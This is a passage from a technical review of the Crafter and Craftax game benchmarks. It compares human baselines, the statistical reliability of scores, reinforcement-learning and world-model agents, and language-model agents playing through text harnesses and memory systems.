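The large version of DreamerV3, an agent that practises in a learned simulator of the game, also passed the human return with ten million steps, but not the human score. Burchi and Timofte's agent passed both, with a return of 16.8 and a score of 58.1%. But it collected a diamond in only 0.5% of games, against 12% for the human players, and made up for this with easier achievements such as placing a furnace.

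### How strong the human baseline is

The human players Hafner calls experts had only several hours of practice and missed the diamond in most of their games. Beating their average shows that an agent plays better than a person with that much practice. The average is well below the best a person could do, since these same players occasionally unlocked every achievement.

They lost some points for reasons that had little to do with skill, since they often skipped the wood sword and left saplings unplanted. If they had always made the sword and planted every sapling they collected, their overall success rates would give a score of about 56% instead of 52%. An agent rewarded for each of these actions has a reason to do them every time.

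The comparison is also unfair to the agents because a trained agent's score includes its first clumsy games, while the players' success rates leave out their hours of practice. The return is the fairer comparison of final skill, since it is measured after practice for both. The players also used the original Crafter, while Dedieu, Kim and their colleagues trained agents in Craftax-Classic.

The human figures are uncertain. To imitate separate training runs, Hafner split the 100 games at random into five groups of 20, calculated a score for each group and averaged the five, which gave 50.5% with a spread of 6.8 points. Pooling all 100 games gives a higher score, about 52%, because a small group can easily contain no game with a rare achievement, which lowers its score. The diamond rate is based on 12 successes, so the true rate for these players could plausibly be from 7% to 20%. The spread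 in the human return is 10.5% of the maximum return, more than the margins by which Dedieu's and Kim's agents exceed the human return.

### What a handful of games can show

Playing one game of Crafter takes hundreds of calls to a language model, and most published averages come from few games. Paglieri and colleagues used ten games per model. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, which republishes results from the suite's leaderboard, lists 5 to 25 runs per task across the six games.

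Wu and colleagues report a standard error of 4.4 points for Gemini-3-Pro over ten games, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, or three achievements, between single games. The top four models in their comparison score between 49.5% and 57.3%, with standard errors of 3 to 6 points. Ten games are enough to distinguish these models from much weaker ones, but too few to rank them against each other. Detecting a five-point difference with any confidence would take about 60 games per model.

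Small samples are even less reliable for rare achievements. A model that collects a diamond in one game out of ten has a 35% chance of collecting none in a set of ten. This affects the Crafter score most. If an agent with a score of 40% gets its first diamond in one of ten games, the diamond's success rate rises from 0% to 10% and the score rises by almost five points. The progress rate rises by less than half a point, so it is the steadier measure when the budget allows only a few games.

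Reporting the best game instead of the average inflates the score. *MAGE* (2026) reports the highest achievement rate across five games of 500 steps and calls this the BALROG protocol, although Paglieri and colleagues average their games. For a model that averages 50% with a standard deviation of 14 points between games, the best of five would typically be about 66%. *MAGE* treats its Crafter result as mixed because results vary about as much between random seeds as between the methods it compares.

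Better test designs get more information from a limited number of games. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) uses three runs of 30 test worlds each and gives every method the same worlds, so that none benefits from easier maps. *ENGRAM* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the worlds already played, keeping each world's full record of achievements together, and recalculating the result each time. This accounts for chance in the choice of worlds but not in training, where a second run might produce a different agent.

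A trained agent's score can change by more than its reported standard error when the method is reimplemented. Dedieu and colleagues reported a score of 27.9% for their best agent, averaged over ten training runs with a standard error of 0.6 points. Kim and colleagues reimplemented the method and got 24.9%, a gap five times the standard error, while the return changed by less than one point.

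## Agents trained by trial and error

The first agents that Hafner trained on Crafter in 2021 played far worse than people. After one million steps, DreamerV2 had a Crafter score of 10.0%, PPO 4.6% and Rainbow 4.3%, compared with 50.5% for human players and 1.6% for random actions. DreamerV2 collected stone in 42.7% of its games and coal in 14.7%, but it made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%. None of the agents collected iron. In a run of fifty million steps, DreamerV2 made iron tools in a few games. It also dug tunnels, bridged lakes and closed itself into caves at night, although the game has no achievements for these.

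PPO and DreamerV2 are examples of the two main ways agents learn the game. PPO adjusts its choice of actions directly, using the rewards it collects. DreamerV2 also learns a simulator of the game, called a world model, and trains inside it.

### Learning directly from reward

PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, trains a neural network called the policy. The policy takes the current observation and gives each of the 17 actions a probability, and the agent samples its next action from these probabilities. Before training, all the actions are about equally likely. A second output, the value function, estimates how much more reward the agent will collect from its current situation.

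Training repeats one cycle many times. The agent plays for a while, and the program checks whether the game went better or worse after each action than the value function had predicted. It makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, corrects the value function, and starts again with the new policy. The calculation is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

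Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and V(sₜ) is the value function's estimate at that step. The discount γ, typically 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. The first line measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the value function predicted. The second adds up these differences from the action onward, with λ controlling how quickly later ones lose weight. The total, Aₜ, determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one cycle, so that a few lucky games don't ruin a policy that mostly works. With the usual setting, once an action has become 20% more likely than it was during play, increasing its probability further doesn't improve the training objective.

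### Why the deep rewards come late

An agent can only reinforce something it has already done. Hafner's random agent collected wood in 24.4% of its games, placed a table in 4.4%, made a wood pickaxe in 0.3% and collected almost no stone. An untrained PPO agent starts out much the same. It has to place a table by luck and learn to do so reliably before it has a fair chance of making a pickaxe by luck, and the same happens at each further level of the tree.

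*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* examines an additional problem with crafting actions. "Make iron pickaxe" does nothing in almost every situation an agent encounters early in training, so the agent learns to choose it less often. Because a single network covers all situations, the agent can also become less likely to choose it in the few where it would work.

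Assigning credit to early actions is just as hard. Park and colleagues' expert agent needed a median of 712 steps to reach a diamond, and at γ = 0.99 a reward that far away adds less than a thousandth of a point to the value estimate at the start of the game. With λ at 0.8, a prediction error has less than 1% of its weight left after 20 steps. Beyond that, the value function has to carry credit back in stages. It first learns to assign a high value to standing in front of a diamond with an iron pickaxe, then to holding iron near a furnace, and so on back to the first tree.

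Naderi, Akherati and Chen trained a PPO agent on symbolic observations in Craftax-Classic for up to 100 billion steps. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* lists the agent's success rates during training.

| Achievement | 1 million steps | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 89.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
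| Make wood pickaxe | 18.3% | 84.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0% | 20.9% | 92.8% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect iron | 0% | 0.9% | 76.5% | 93.4% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% | 35.3% | 74.4% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Collect diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 14.9% | 30.5% | 41.7% |
| Eat plant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 52.8% |

Agents learned to make roughly one more tool with each tenfold increase in training steps: the wood pickaxe at one million, the stone pickaxe at ten million, and the iron pickaxe at 100 million. Collecting a diamond came next, and eating a plant, which requires a long wait for the sapling to ripen, came later still.

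These figures understate what PPO can do in a million steps. Naderi and colleagues ran 1,024 games at once and updated the policy every 65,536 steps, which allowed only 15 updates in the first million.

### What the value function contains

Naderi and colleagues then tested the agent from the ten-billion-step mark by changing one thing in a real game moment and observing how the value estimate changed. For the diamond, they used 3,483 moments at which the agent was facing a diamond and carrying an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and the pickaxe, to test whether the network had merely learned to associate diamonds with reward, regardless of whether the agent had a pickaxe. The estimate was highest for the diamond and pickaxe together in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ranking. The same test on iron and the stone pickaxe gave 87.7%.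 The estimate was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one in 99.3% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

The network also followed a cruder rule, lowering its estimate when the inventory was fuller. This agent has no memory, so a full inventory is its best sign that it has already collected most of the rewards. When the researchers swapped early and late inventories, the late one lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes in 89.1% of game pairs. The rule can override the technology tree's requirements. When the agent sees stone, the estimate is typically lower if it has a wood pickaxe than if it doesn't, even though it needs the pickaxe to collect the stone.

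Naderi and colleagues call this an implicit world model, using the term loosely, since the network rates situations but can't simulate how the game will unfold. The diamond and iron tests also used moments just before a success, so they are good evidence that the network combines tool and material correctly when the reward is one action away, but weaker evidence about the long chain of steps leading up to it.

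The reward also affected how this agent's games ended, with 69.0% of 10,000 test games ending in lava. Once an agent has collected most of the achievements, most of the remaining reward comes from changes in health, and losing a point now to regain it later is a slight net loss after discounting. Lava in Craftax-Classic ends the game without the usual penalty for lost health, while a starving agent loses 0.1 reward per point of health. In 99.2% of the lava deaths, the player's food, water or energy was at two or below. Nearly two thirds of the games without a diamond also ended this way, so the agent was giving up games in which it might still have found one. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 points for dying, did not do this and did much better on diamonds and plants, so part of the first agent's low diamond rate came from the reward rule.

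### Practising inside a learned simulator

DreamerV2 and its successor DreamerV3 learn more from each step of play. An encoder compresses every image into a short code. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the game so far, predicts the next code from the current code and the agent's action. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the game continues, and rebuild the image from the code. All of these train on recorded play. The agent then practises inside the learned model, starting from recorded moments and typically continuing for 15 imagined steps, and the policy and value function learn from the imagined rewards. One recorded moment can be the starting point for many different continuations. The agent then plays more of the real game with the improved policy, and the cycle repeats.

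The weakness is that the policy can't learn about anything missing from the simulator. Burchi and Timofte examined the images that DreamerV3 reconstructed worst and found that diamonds and skeletons' arrows were missing. They represented each image with a 4 by 4 grid of codes instead of a single code, and replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which can look back over a long stretch of the recorded game. At ten million steps, the medium-sized DreamerV3 scored 34.9%. The grid alone raised the score to 40.4%, the transformer alone lowered it to 31.8%, and the two together raised it to 58.1%. These results suggest that a longer memory helps only if the codes preserve the details.

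Some researchers train the world model without having it reconstruct images. The one in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) learns to predict its own internal representation of what comes next.

Dedieu and colleagues used a transformer world model that treats an image much as a language model treats text, as a series of tokens. They reported how much each design choice added to the return, as a share of the maximum, after one million steps:

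- The basic version, which trained the policy only on imagined play, reached 31.9%.
- Training on both real and imagined play raised this to 43.4%.
- Cutting the image into 81 small squares, each with its own token, raised it to 58.9%.
- Fixing the meaning of each token once it had entered the vocabulary raised it to 65.0%.
- Predicting all the tokens of the next image at once raised it to 67.4%.

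The agent also did better when it began practising in the simulator only after 200,000 real steps. When it started at once, the return fell to 33.5%. An agent that practises in an inaccurate simulator learns the wrong rules for the technology tree. The basic version of the simulator, for example, sometimes added wood to the inventory for no reason, or let the player plant a sapling that it didn't have.

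These results depend on squares that match Crafter's cells exactly, at 7 by 7 pixels. The return dropped to 57.3% with squares of 5 by 5 and to 45.6% with squares of 9 by 9. The method is also slow. Dedieu and colleagues report 759 minutes of training, compared with 15 minutes for their best agent without a world model, which reached 55.5%. At the 405,000 steps per second that Craftax-Classic can reach, ten billion real steps take about seven hours, less than the world-model agent needed for one million. The hardware and networks differ, but in a game this fast a world model reduces the number of real steps needed without shortening training. It is more useful where each real step is slow, as in Minecraft or robotics.

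### Progress at one million steps

The table lists agents trained for one million steps. Some played the original Crafter and others Craftax-Classic.

| Agent | Year | Crafter score | Return as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2021 | 1.6% | 10% |
| Rainbow | 2021 | 4.3% | 23% |
| PPO | 2021 | 4.6% | 19% |
| DreamerV2 | 2021 | 10.0% | 41% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 14.5% | 53.2% |
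| PPO with a larger network | 2023 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Curious Replay | 2023 | 19.4% | – |
| Achievement distillation | 2023 | 21.8% | 57.3% |
| Dedieu and colleagues, no world model | 2025 | 16.8% | 55.5% |
| Dedieu and colleagues, world model | 2025 | 27.9% | 67.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, world model | 2026 | 35.6% | 72.5% |
| Human players | 2021 | 50.5% | 65.0% |

Dedieu and colleagues were the first to pass the human return within this budget, and the published version of their paper gives their agent a higher return of 69.7%. Δ-IRIS, another world-model agent, had passed the human return in 2024 using ten million steps, with a return of 16.1 against 14.3 for the human players. Kim and colleagues' agent scores highest on both measures among the agents in the table.

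Some of the early progress came from better engineering. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) kept PPO's learning rule but enlarged the network and normalised its internal signals and value targets. These changes raised the score from 8.2% to 15.6%, slightly above DreamerV3, using 4 million parameters to DreamerV3's 201 million. The 2021 PPO baseline had therefore understated how well agents could learn directly from reward.

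An agent can collect the ingredients for a tool in most of its games and still never make the tool. In Burchi and Timofte's comparison at ten million steps, Δ-IRIS collected coal in 90.6% of its test games, placed a furnace in 95.3% and collected iron in 76.6%, but it never made an iron pickaxe. Human players who had iron but never made the pickaxe usually lacked a furnace. Δ-IRIS usually had one, so it had probably never tried the pickaxe-making action, one of 17 available, while carrying all the materials and standing near both a table and a furnace. Burchi and Timofte's own agent made the pickaxe in 41.5% of its games.

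### Learning the order of the achievements

Moon and colleagues used the enlarged PPO agent to study whether a network learns the order of the achievements. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier to predict from its internal state which of the 22 achievements the agent would unlock next. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, well above chance, but its confidence in its predictions was low.

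Their method, achievement distillation, strengthens this ability through contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related things similar internal representations and unrelated things different ones. Within one game, it pulls the representation of each moment towards that of the achievement that came next. For an achievement g, a moment p that led up to it and another moment n drawn at random from the same game, the training minimises

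L = −log( exp(p·g/τ) / (exp(p·g/τ) + exp(n·g/τ)) )

The dot product p·g is large when the two representations are similar, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates the two moments. The loss is small when p is much closer to the achievement than n is. A second part of the method matches corresponding achievements across two games and makes their representations more similar, so that "placed a table" is represented similarly in every world. The policy also receives the representation of the last achievement as a form of memory.

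The classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6%. The Crafter score rose from 15.6% to 19.0% with the first part alone, to 20.4% with the matching added, and to 21.8% with the memory added as well. The agent collected iron in just over 3% of its games, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3, and made iron tools in about 0.01% of them.

Dedieu and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because, in their view, it uses outside knowledge of Crafter's achievement hierarchy. Moon and colleagues state that the agent is not told the number of achievements or their dependencies and has to infer them from the rewards, and their description of the method supports this. However, the method assumes that each reward marks a distinct achievement and that achievements recur across games. These assumptions suit Crafter better than a game with frequent small rewards.

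### Craftax remains unsolved

The full Craftax game is much harder. At one million steps, Dedieu and colleagues' world-model agent collected 5.4% of the maximum return, against 2.3% for the best earlier agent. Even after a billion steps, the best agent as of November 2025, which combined PPO with a transformer as its memory, averaged only about 18%, according to Al Omari and colleagues. That is about 41 of the 226 points, roughly what an agent would earn with all 25 basic achievements and five of the intermediate ones.

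Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, write that no existing method has solved Craftax and suspect that its achievements are too sparse a signal. They replace the achievements with 512 goals, from standing next to a tree to making a diamond pickaxe, and give the agent one at a time. An agent that passes coal on its way to water could learn something about finding coal, but ordinary training discards that information. Their network estimates the value of every action for all 512 goals at once, so each step of play improves its estimates for every goal. This slows training by only 34% compared with learning one goal, while repeating the update for each goal would be 264 times slower.

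The network did worse on some easy goals because it had to produce outputs for every goal without receiving the current goal as input. The researchers therefore trained a second network that receives the goal as input and learns partly from the first. The pair had the highest average success rate across the goals. This success rate is not comparable with the 18%, which is a share of the game's own reward.

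### The Minecraft diamond

Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft was a research goal before Crafter existed. In the 2019 MineRL competition, each team's agent had eight million steps in the game and recordings of human play to learn from, but none obtained a diamond. OpenAI's VPT (2022) used much more human data. A model trained on about 2,000 hours of recorded play inferred which keys people were pressing in 70,000 hours of online video. VPT learned to imitate those players, which took nine days on 720 GPUs, and then improved through reinforcement learning until it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

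DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, collected diamonds without any human recordings. Training took 100 million steps, equal to about 58 days of continuous play, and ran for roughly nine days on one GPU. The researchers made the task easier than the ordinary game by rewarding each new item on the way to the diamond and making blocks quicker to break. Dreamer 4 later learned to collect diamonds entirely from recorded play, using a hundredth of VPT's data.

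### Language models that set the goals

A language model can decide what a trained agent should practise. In Qi and colleagues' 2025 method, a language model writes a function that ranks possible goals, and the program blocks actions that don't fit the current goal. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) compare their method with two earlier ones, ELLM and OMNI. ELLM describes the current situation to a language model, asks it for sensible goals, and rewards the agent when what happens resembles one of them. OMNI asks a language model for new tasks that are interesting and not too hard, and writes each one as a fixed sequence of conditions.

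In CODE-SHARP, the language model writes short Python programs, one per skill. Each program contains a test for success and a list of conditions, each linked to another skill that can satisfy it. The program for a stone pickaxe checks whether the agent has wood, has stone and is near a table. If wood is missing, it passes control to the program for collecting wood, and if stone is missing, to the program for mining stone, which may in turn call for a wood pickaxe. These checks run at every step, so an agent that has used up its wood on a table goes back to collecting wood. The agent receives the name of its current skill and a reward for completing it. A new skill enters the collection only if the agent's success rate at it improves by at least five percentage points in a trial.

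Bornemann and colleagues trained each agent in Craftax-Classic for 100 million steps, without the game's own reward:

| Method | Median success rate over the 22 achievements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ELLM | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| OMNI | 15.8% | 39.2% |
| CODE-SHARP with fixed sequences | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8% | 67.2% |

The version with fixed sequences had the same skills but listed every step in advance, so the gap in the last two rows comes largely from rechecking the prerequisites during the game. The language model also made more mistakes when it had to write out whole sequences.

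Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the game's own reward for the same number of steps as CODE-SHARP, though with a different network. The PPO agent's average works out at 79%, well above CODE-SHARP's, and its median at 92%, slightly below CODE-SHARP's. But CODE-SHARP made iron pickaxes in over 94% of games, compared with 35% for the PPO agent, and collected diamonds in 16%, compared with 0.7%. Its advantage was in the later parts of the technology tree, where the game's reward gives the least guidance.

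Much of that advantage comes from information that PPO never receives. The language model reads the game's source code, which contains every recipe. Bornemann and colleagues removed all references to the 22 achievements, but the prerequisites remain in the code, so the language model copies the technology tree instead of discovering it. The agent still has to learn everything else, including how to find iron and stay alive.

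They also ran the method in the full Craftax for two billion steps, which took about three days and produced 90 skills on average. A language model then combined the skills into plans for four groups of tasks. The agent's score, a geometric mean of its success rates on the parts of each task, was 50.5. An agent trained on Craftax's own rewards and then tuned on each group scored 47.9. In these tests the player's health could not fall below a minimum, which removed much of the danger that normally ends a game. A language model that played the same tasks directly, with access to the source code, scored 6.7.

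## Language models playing Crafter through text

A language model takes in and produces text, so it plays a game through a harness, software that describes the game to the model, records what has happened and carries out the actions the model chooses. The trained agents in the previous section began by pressing buttons at random and learned every rule by trial and error. A language model usually plays Crafter without practice, but its training data includes text about pickaxes, furnaces and Minecraft, so it may start with some knowledge of what a table is for.

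### From the game to words and back

At each step, the harness describes the game state in a short text. The model replies with the name of an action, and the harness carries it out. The harness then adds the action and a description of the new state to its record and sends the record back to the model.

In BALROG, the suite of six games by Paglieri and colleagues, the first message gives the model a list of Crafter's 17 actions with a few words on each, a list of the 22 achievements, and an instruction to complete as many achievements as it can. Every later message describes the current situation. In the paper's sample, the player has nine points each of health, food, drink and energy and an empty inventory, with grass one step to the west, a tree three steps to the north-west and a cow three steps to the west. If the model replies with something that isn't a valid action, the harness reports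 the error and the player does nothing for that step.

These descriptions leave out some of what a person would see on the screen. The sample mentions one tree and one patch of grass, so the model can't tell whether the tree stands alone or at the edge of a forest. "Three steps to the north-west" is also ambiguous because the player can't move diagonally and the phrase doesn't give the number of steps north and west.

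In this invented example, the harness tells the model that the player has one piece of wood and a drink level of 5 out of 9, with water four steps to the east and a tree directly in front. The model answers "Place Table". A table takes two pieces of wood, so nothing happens and the next description is the same. The model has to notice that the player still has the wood and that no table has appeared, and conclude that it needs more wood. If it does, it answers "Do" to chop the tree, and the next description lists two pieces of wood. Otherwise, it may keep answering "Place Table" while the player gets thirstier.

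A language model retains no information between steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the harness has to store past observations and actions and build each new prompt from them. This record grows with every step, and so does the cost of sending it, so harnesses usually cut it. BALROG keeps the latest 16 observations, less than 1% of a 2,000-step game, although researchers who submit their own agents may change this limit. A lake that the player left 20 steps ago is no longer in the model's input, and the model can find it again only by luck or by using a location it wrote down earlier.

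### Playing from the manual

SPRING (2023) gave GPT-4 the source text of Hafner's Crafter paper as a manual. At each step, GPT-4 answered a series of questions about its situation, with later answers building on earlier ones, and the last answer became the action. SPRING scored 27.3% on Crafter, nearly double DreamerV3's 14.5%, although DreamerV3 had trained for a million steps and GPT-4 had not trained on the game.

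Hafner's paper, used as a manual, leaves out the amounts of material needed, so a model that has read it still has to discover by trial that one piece of wood won't make a table. AgentKit (2024) kept the idea of linked questions and added steps in which the model reviews what happened and records what it has learned, so it can fill in missing rules during the game.

SmartPlay (2023) included Crafter in a suite of games for language models, and BALROG adopted SmartPlay's method of describing the game in words. BALROG gives the model much less information than a research paper would. Its list of actions includes the requirements for each tool, such as wood, stone and a nearby table for a stone pickaxe. But it doesn't mention the wood or stone needed to place a table or furnace, or explain that the player needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone. The model has to know these rules already or learn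 them from failed attempts. The game can therefore be harder for the same model in one harness than in another, so scores from different harnesses aren't directly comparable.

### BALROG's results, 2024 to 2026

BALROG reports the average progress rate over ten games. Wu and colleagues, who used the same harness, list a limit of 2,000 steps per game, a fifth of Hafner's limit.

In the first results, from November 2024, GPT-4o had the highest text-only score at 33.1%, or just over seven achievements per game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all within three points of it, too close to rank with ten games each. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored 12.7%, or 2.8 achievements. Hafner's random agent scored about the same, so the smallest model gained little or nothing from reading the descriptions.

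The models could collect wood, make simple tools, drink and fight, but Paglieri and colleagues observed that they never learned to build shelters for protection at night. Park and colleagues' trained expert routinely built shelters.

Paglieri and colleagues gave the models a picture of the current scene in addition to the text. The picture's flat, tiled graphics look little like the photographs these models mostly train on, so the researchers tried a second version that shows the same scene with Minecraft's 3D models and textures.

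| Model (2024) | Text only | Text and 2D picture | Text and 3D Minecraft picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 37.3% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.7% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.2% | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.2% | 23.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.0% | 20.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.9% | 19.9% | 17.3% |

Llama 3.2 90B lost more than two thirds of its score when it received a picture along with the same text. That drop is far larger than chance could explain, but chance could explain most of the other differences between the first two columns, because the standard errors are mostly between two and four points. The scores also vary between versions of the results. BALROG's documentation page *Crafter* lists GPT-4o mini at 12.7% on text, compared with 15.9% in the paper.

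Six of the seven models did worse with Minecraft's graphics than with the flat ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by almost 12 points. The internet is full of Minecraft images, so the Minecraft version should have helped if the models had struggled with the flat pictures mainly because they looked unfamiliar. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the models may instead have trouble reasoning about space, though they call these results preliminary.

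Scores have risen since then. In leaderboard figures that Wu and colleagues collected in July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with a progress rate of 57.3%, or 12.6 achievements per game. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have 55.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 has 49.5%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 has 36.4%. Human players in Hafner's recordings reached 63%, with up to 10,000 steps per game. The list predates Gemini 4.

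Three successive versions of Gemini scored between 55% and 57%, with standard errors of four to six points, so the newer versions show no measurable gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro under this harness. The limit could lie in the models or in the harness, which shows them only the last 16 steps. Because the leaderboard uses one fixed harness, separating these explanations takes experiments that keep the same model and change one part of the agent.

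### How often to plan

A model can write a plan before it acts, for example to gather five pieces of wood and then look for stone. A ReAct agent does this at every step, while the plain BALROG agent never does. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) tested both extremes and the options in between. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a new plan every step, every two steps, every four, every eight and so on, playing 100 games of Crafter per setting. It made the most progress at intermediate intervals and less when it planned more often, even though frequent planning used the most text. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern.

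Paglieri and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. A new plan is worth writing when

E[V(c, p′) − V(c, p)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Here c is what the model knows at that moment, p is its existing plan and p′ a new one. V is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given plan, and E is the average over the new plans the model might write. The first cost is the text the model has to produce. The second is the time this takes, which doesn't matter in Crafter because the game waits. The third is the harm from changing course too often, which they write as

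C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If plans are poor, frequent planning is costly because the agent keeps abandoning half-finished work for a new bad idea. If every plan were perfect, Q would be 1 and the cost would vanish.

Nobody measured Q or k, so the formula is a proposed explanation of the pattern that has not been tested directly. The best evidence for it comes from a second task, in which the agent searches a network of connected points while seeing only its surroundings. There, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often.

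Telling a model to plan "only when necessary" didn't work, because the models tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues instead trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide when to plan. Llama 3.3 70B first played 1,024 games as a teacher, making a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. One copy of the small model learned from the teacher's plans and actions, and another learned from the same actions with the plans removed. The copy that saw the plans imitated the teacher better. Both copies were then trained further with PPO, and the one that could plan continued to do better.

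The 8B model's final average reward was 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and it produced 85% less text. The rewards are close enough to treat as equal, so the main result is the reduction in text. Examples of planning were essential. When the 8B model went straight to PPO without them, the version that could plan did worse than the version that couldn't.

None of these agents collected a diamond on its own, but the trained agent did when a person wrote its plans. It also killed a skeleton to reach iron and sealed itself into a cave for the night, which the researchers had never seen it do unaided. The agent could therefore carry out these steps but didn't plan them at the right moment. Paglieri and colleagues present this as a demonstration and don't state how often the guided agent succeeded.

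### Keeping notes

AutoMem, a system by Wu and colleagues, replaces the 16-step window with files on disk, where the model can search, read and write notes. At each step the model decides whether to record what just happened, looks up whatever it needs, and then chooses an action. The player model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is fairly small by 2026 standards.

Two automated loops then improve the system. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the full record of several games, looks for places where the agent went wrong, and rewrites the harness, including its instructions and file layout. The new version plays the same ten worlds as the old one and replaces it only if its average is higher. In the second loop, Claude Opus 4.7 picks out the player model's best decisions about its notes, and a copy of the player model trains on them. The copy then handles the notes, while the original still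 chooses the actions in the game.

| Agent, all with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Progress rate |
|---|---|
| Sees the last 16 steps | 19.6% ± 3.5 |
| Sees the last 16 steps and reasons in writing first | 17.3% ± 2.7 |
| Keeps notes in files | 25.0% ± 5.5 |
| Keeps notes, after five rounds of changes to the harness | 47.3% ± 2.1 |
| The same, with a copy of the model trained to manage the notes | 51.4% ± 3.8 |

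The rise from 25.0% to 47.3% brings a 32-billion-parameter model close to Claude Opus 4.5, and it is too large to be chance. Wu and colleagues attribute it to memory, since the model's weights stayed the same. Their own list of changes doesn't support such a narrow explanation:

- In the first round, the notes gained a file with Crafter's crafting tree and survival rules, along with warnings when health, food or drink ran low or an action kept failing.
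- The second added a checklist of the 22 achievements and a detector for walking back and forth.
- The third listed the items that the player could make with its current materials when a table was in view.
- The fourth worked out the next crafting step from the inventory and named the resource to gather.
- The fifth blocked any crafting or placing action for which the player lacked the materials.

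By the end, the harness was doing much of the planning. Its program that reads the inventory and names the next resource to collect is similar to Park and colleagues' planning program, which works backwards through the technology tree from a goal. Some of the changes, such as the checklist, concerned memory, and the agent wrote fewer duplicate notes. But Wu and colleagues tested all the changes in each round together, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point gain came from better notes and how much from the recipes and blocked actions.

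Selection probably inflates the scores by a few points. Harness changes had to raise the average on the same ten worlds that provide the reported result, so lucky revisions were more likely to be kept. The final gain from training, about four points, could be chance, since it is barely larger than the final figure's standard error of 3.8 points. The training games, however, came from separate worlds.

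A longer history doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Better, Faster, Stronger* gave GPT-5.4-mini the full record of the current game and a richer description of its surroundings than BALROG provides. Every method except a baseline that carried nothing over between games also had 200 practice games to learn from. One method rewrote the model's instructions after every ten games. Others wrote small programs that the model could call, for instance to walk to a given resource in a single decision. Every method ended below 30% on Crafter.

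SpeedRunner performed best. Its coding agent searches the records of past games and revises a shared set of programs. It was also the only method whose cost per game fell as it played more games. In the three other methods that kept notes or programs, the accumulated material eventually outgrew the model's context window, after which they learned nothing new.

A progress rate can't show whether an agent forgot something or remembered it and failed to use it. EMemBench (2026) tests memory more directly by asking a model questions about events in its own game. An agent that answers well but still plays badly needs to improve its decision-making more than its memory.

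### Giving the movements to a trained agent

A language model that chooses every step toward a diamond has to make hundreds of decisions about walking around trees and turning to face the right cell. In Park and colleagues' CrafterDojo experiments, such models almost never made iron tools or collected diamonds.

An alternative was to have the language model make the plan and leave the movements to a trained agent. The model names a goal, such as collecting iron, and the agent works out how to reach it. The same agent often made an iron pickaxe when a planning program gave it goals in the right order, so it could carry out the necessary movements. When a trained agent handles movement, the weak point is the plan, such as one from the language model that called for too little stone.

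A Crafter score measures different things depending on whether the language model or a trained agent controls movement, and neither setup measures planning alone. When the language model chooses each movement, it may fail to find iron because it has a poor sense of direction, forgets the route or plans badly. When the trained agent moves, the score depends on both the model's plan and the agent's ability to follow it.

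### Recalled from Minecraft, or worked out

Crafter's recipes closely resemble Minecraft's, and language models' training data includes a lot of text about Minecraft. A model that makes a table, then a wood pickaxe, then looks for stone may have worked out that order, or it may be repeating a sequence from Minecraft guides. BALROG's prompt leaves out the ingredients for a table, so models that build one anyway are probably relying on knowledge of Minecraft.

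Crafter generates a new map for every game but keeps the same recipes. Paglieri and colleagues' argument that BALROG is hard to solve by memorising, because every game generates a new world, therefore applies to Crafter's map but not its recipes. Newer models may know Crafter's rules as well as Minecraft's, since Hafner's paper and the game's code are public. Ju and colleagues dealt with this problem in Minecraft by filtering out tasks that depend on knowledge of the game.

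Minecraft knowledge can also mislead a model. In Minecraft one log is enough for a crafting table, while Crafter's table takes two pieces of wood. A model that relies on recall will get such details wrong, as Park and colleagues' planner did when it planned as if it could carry its table with it.

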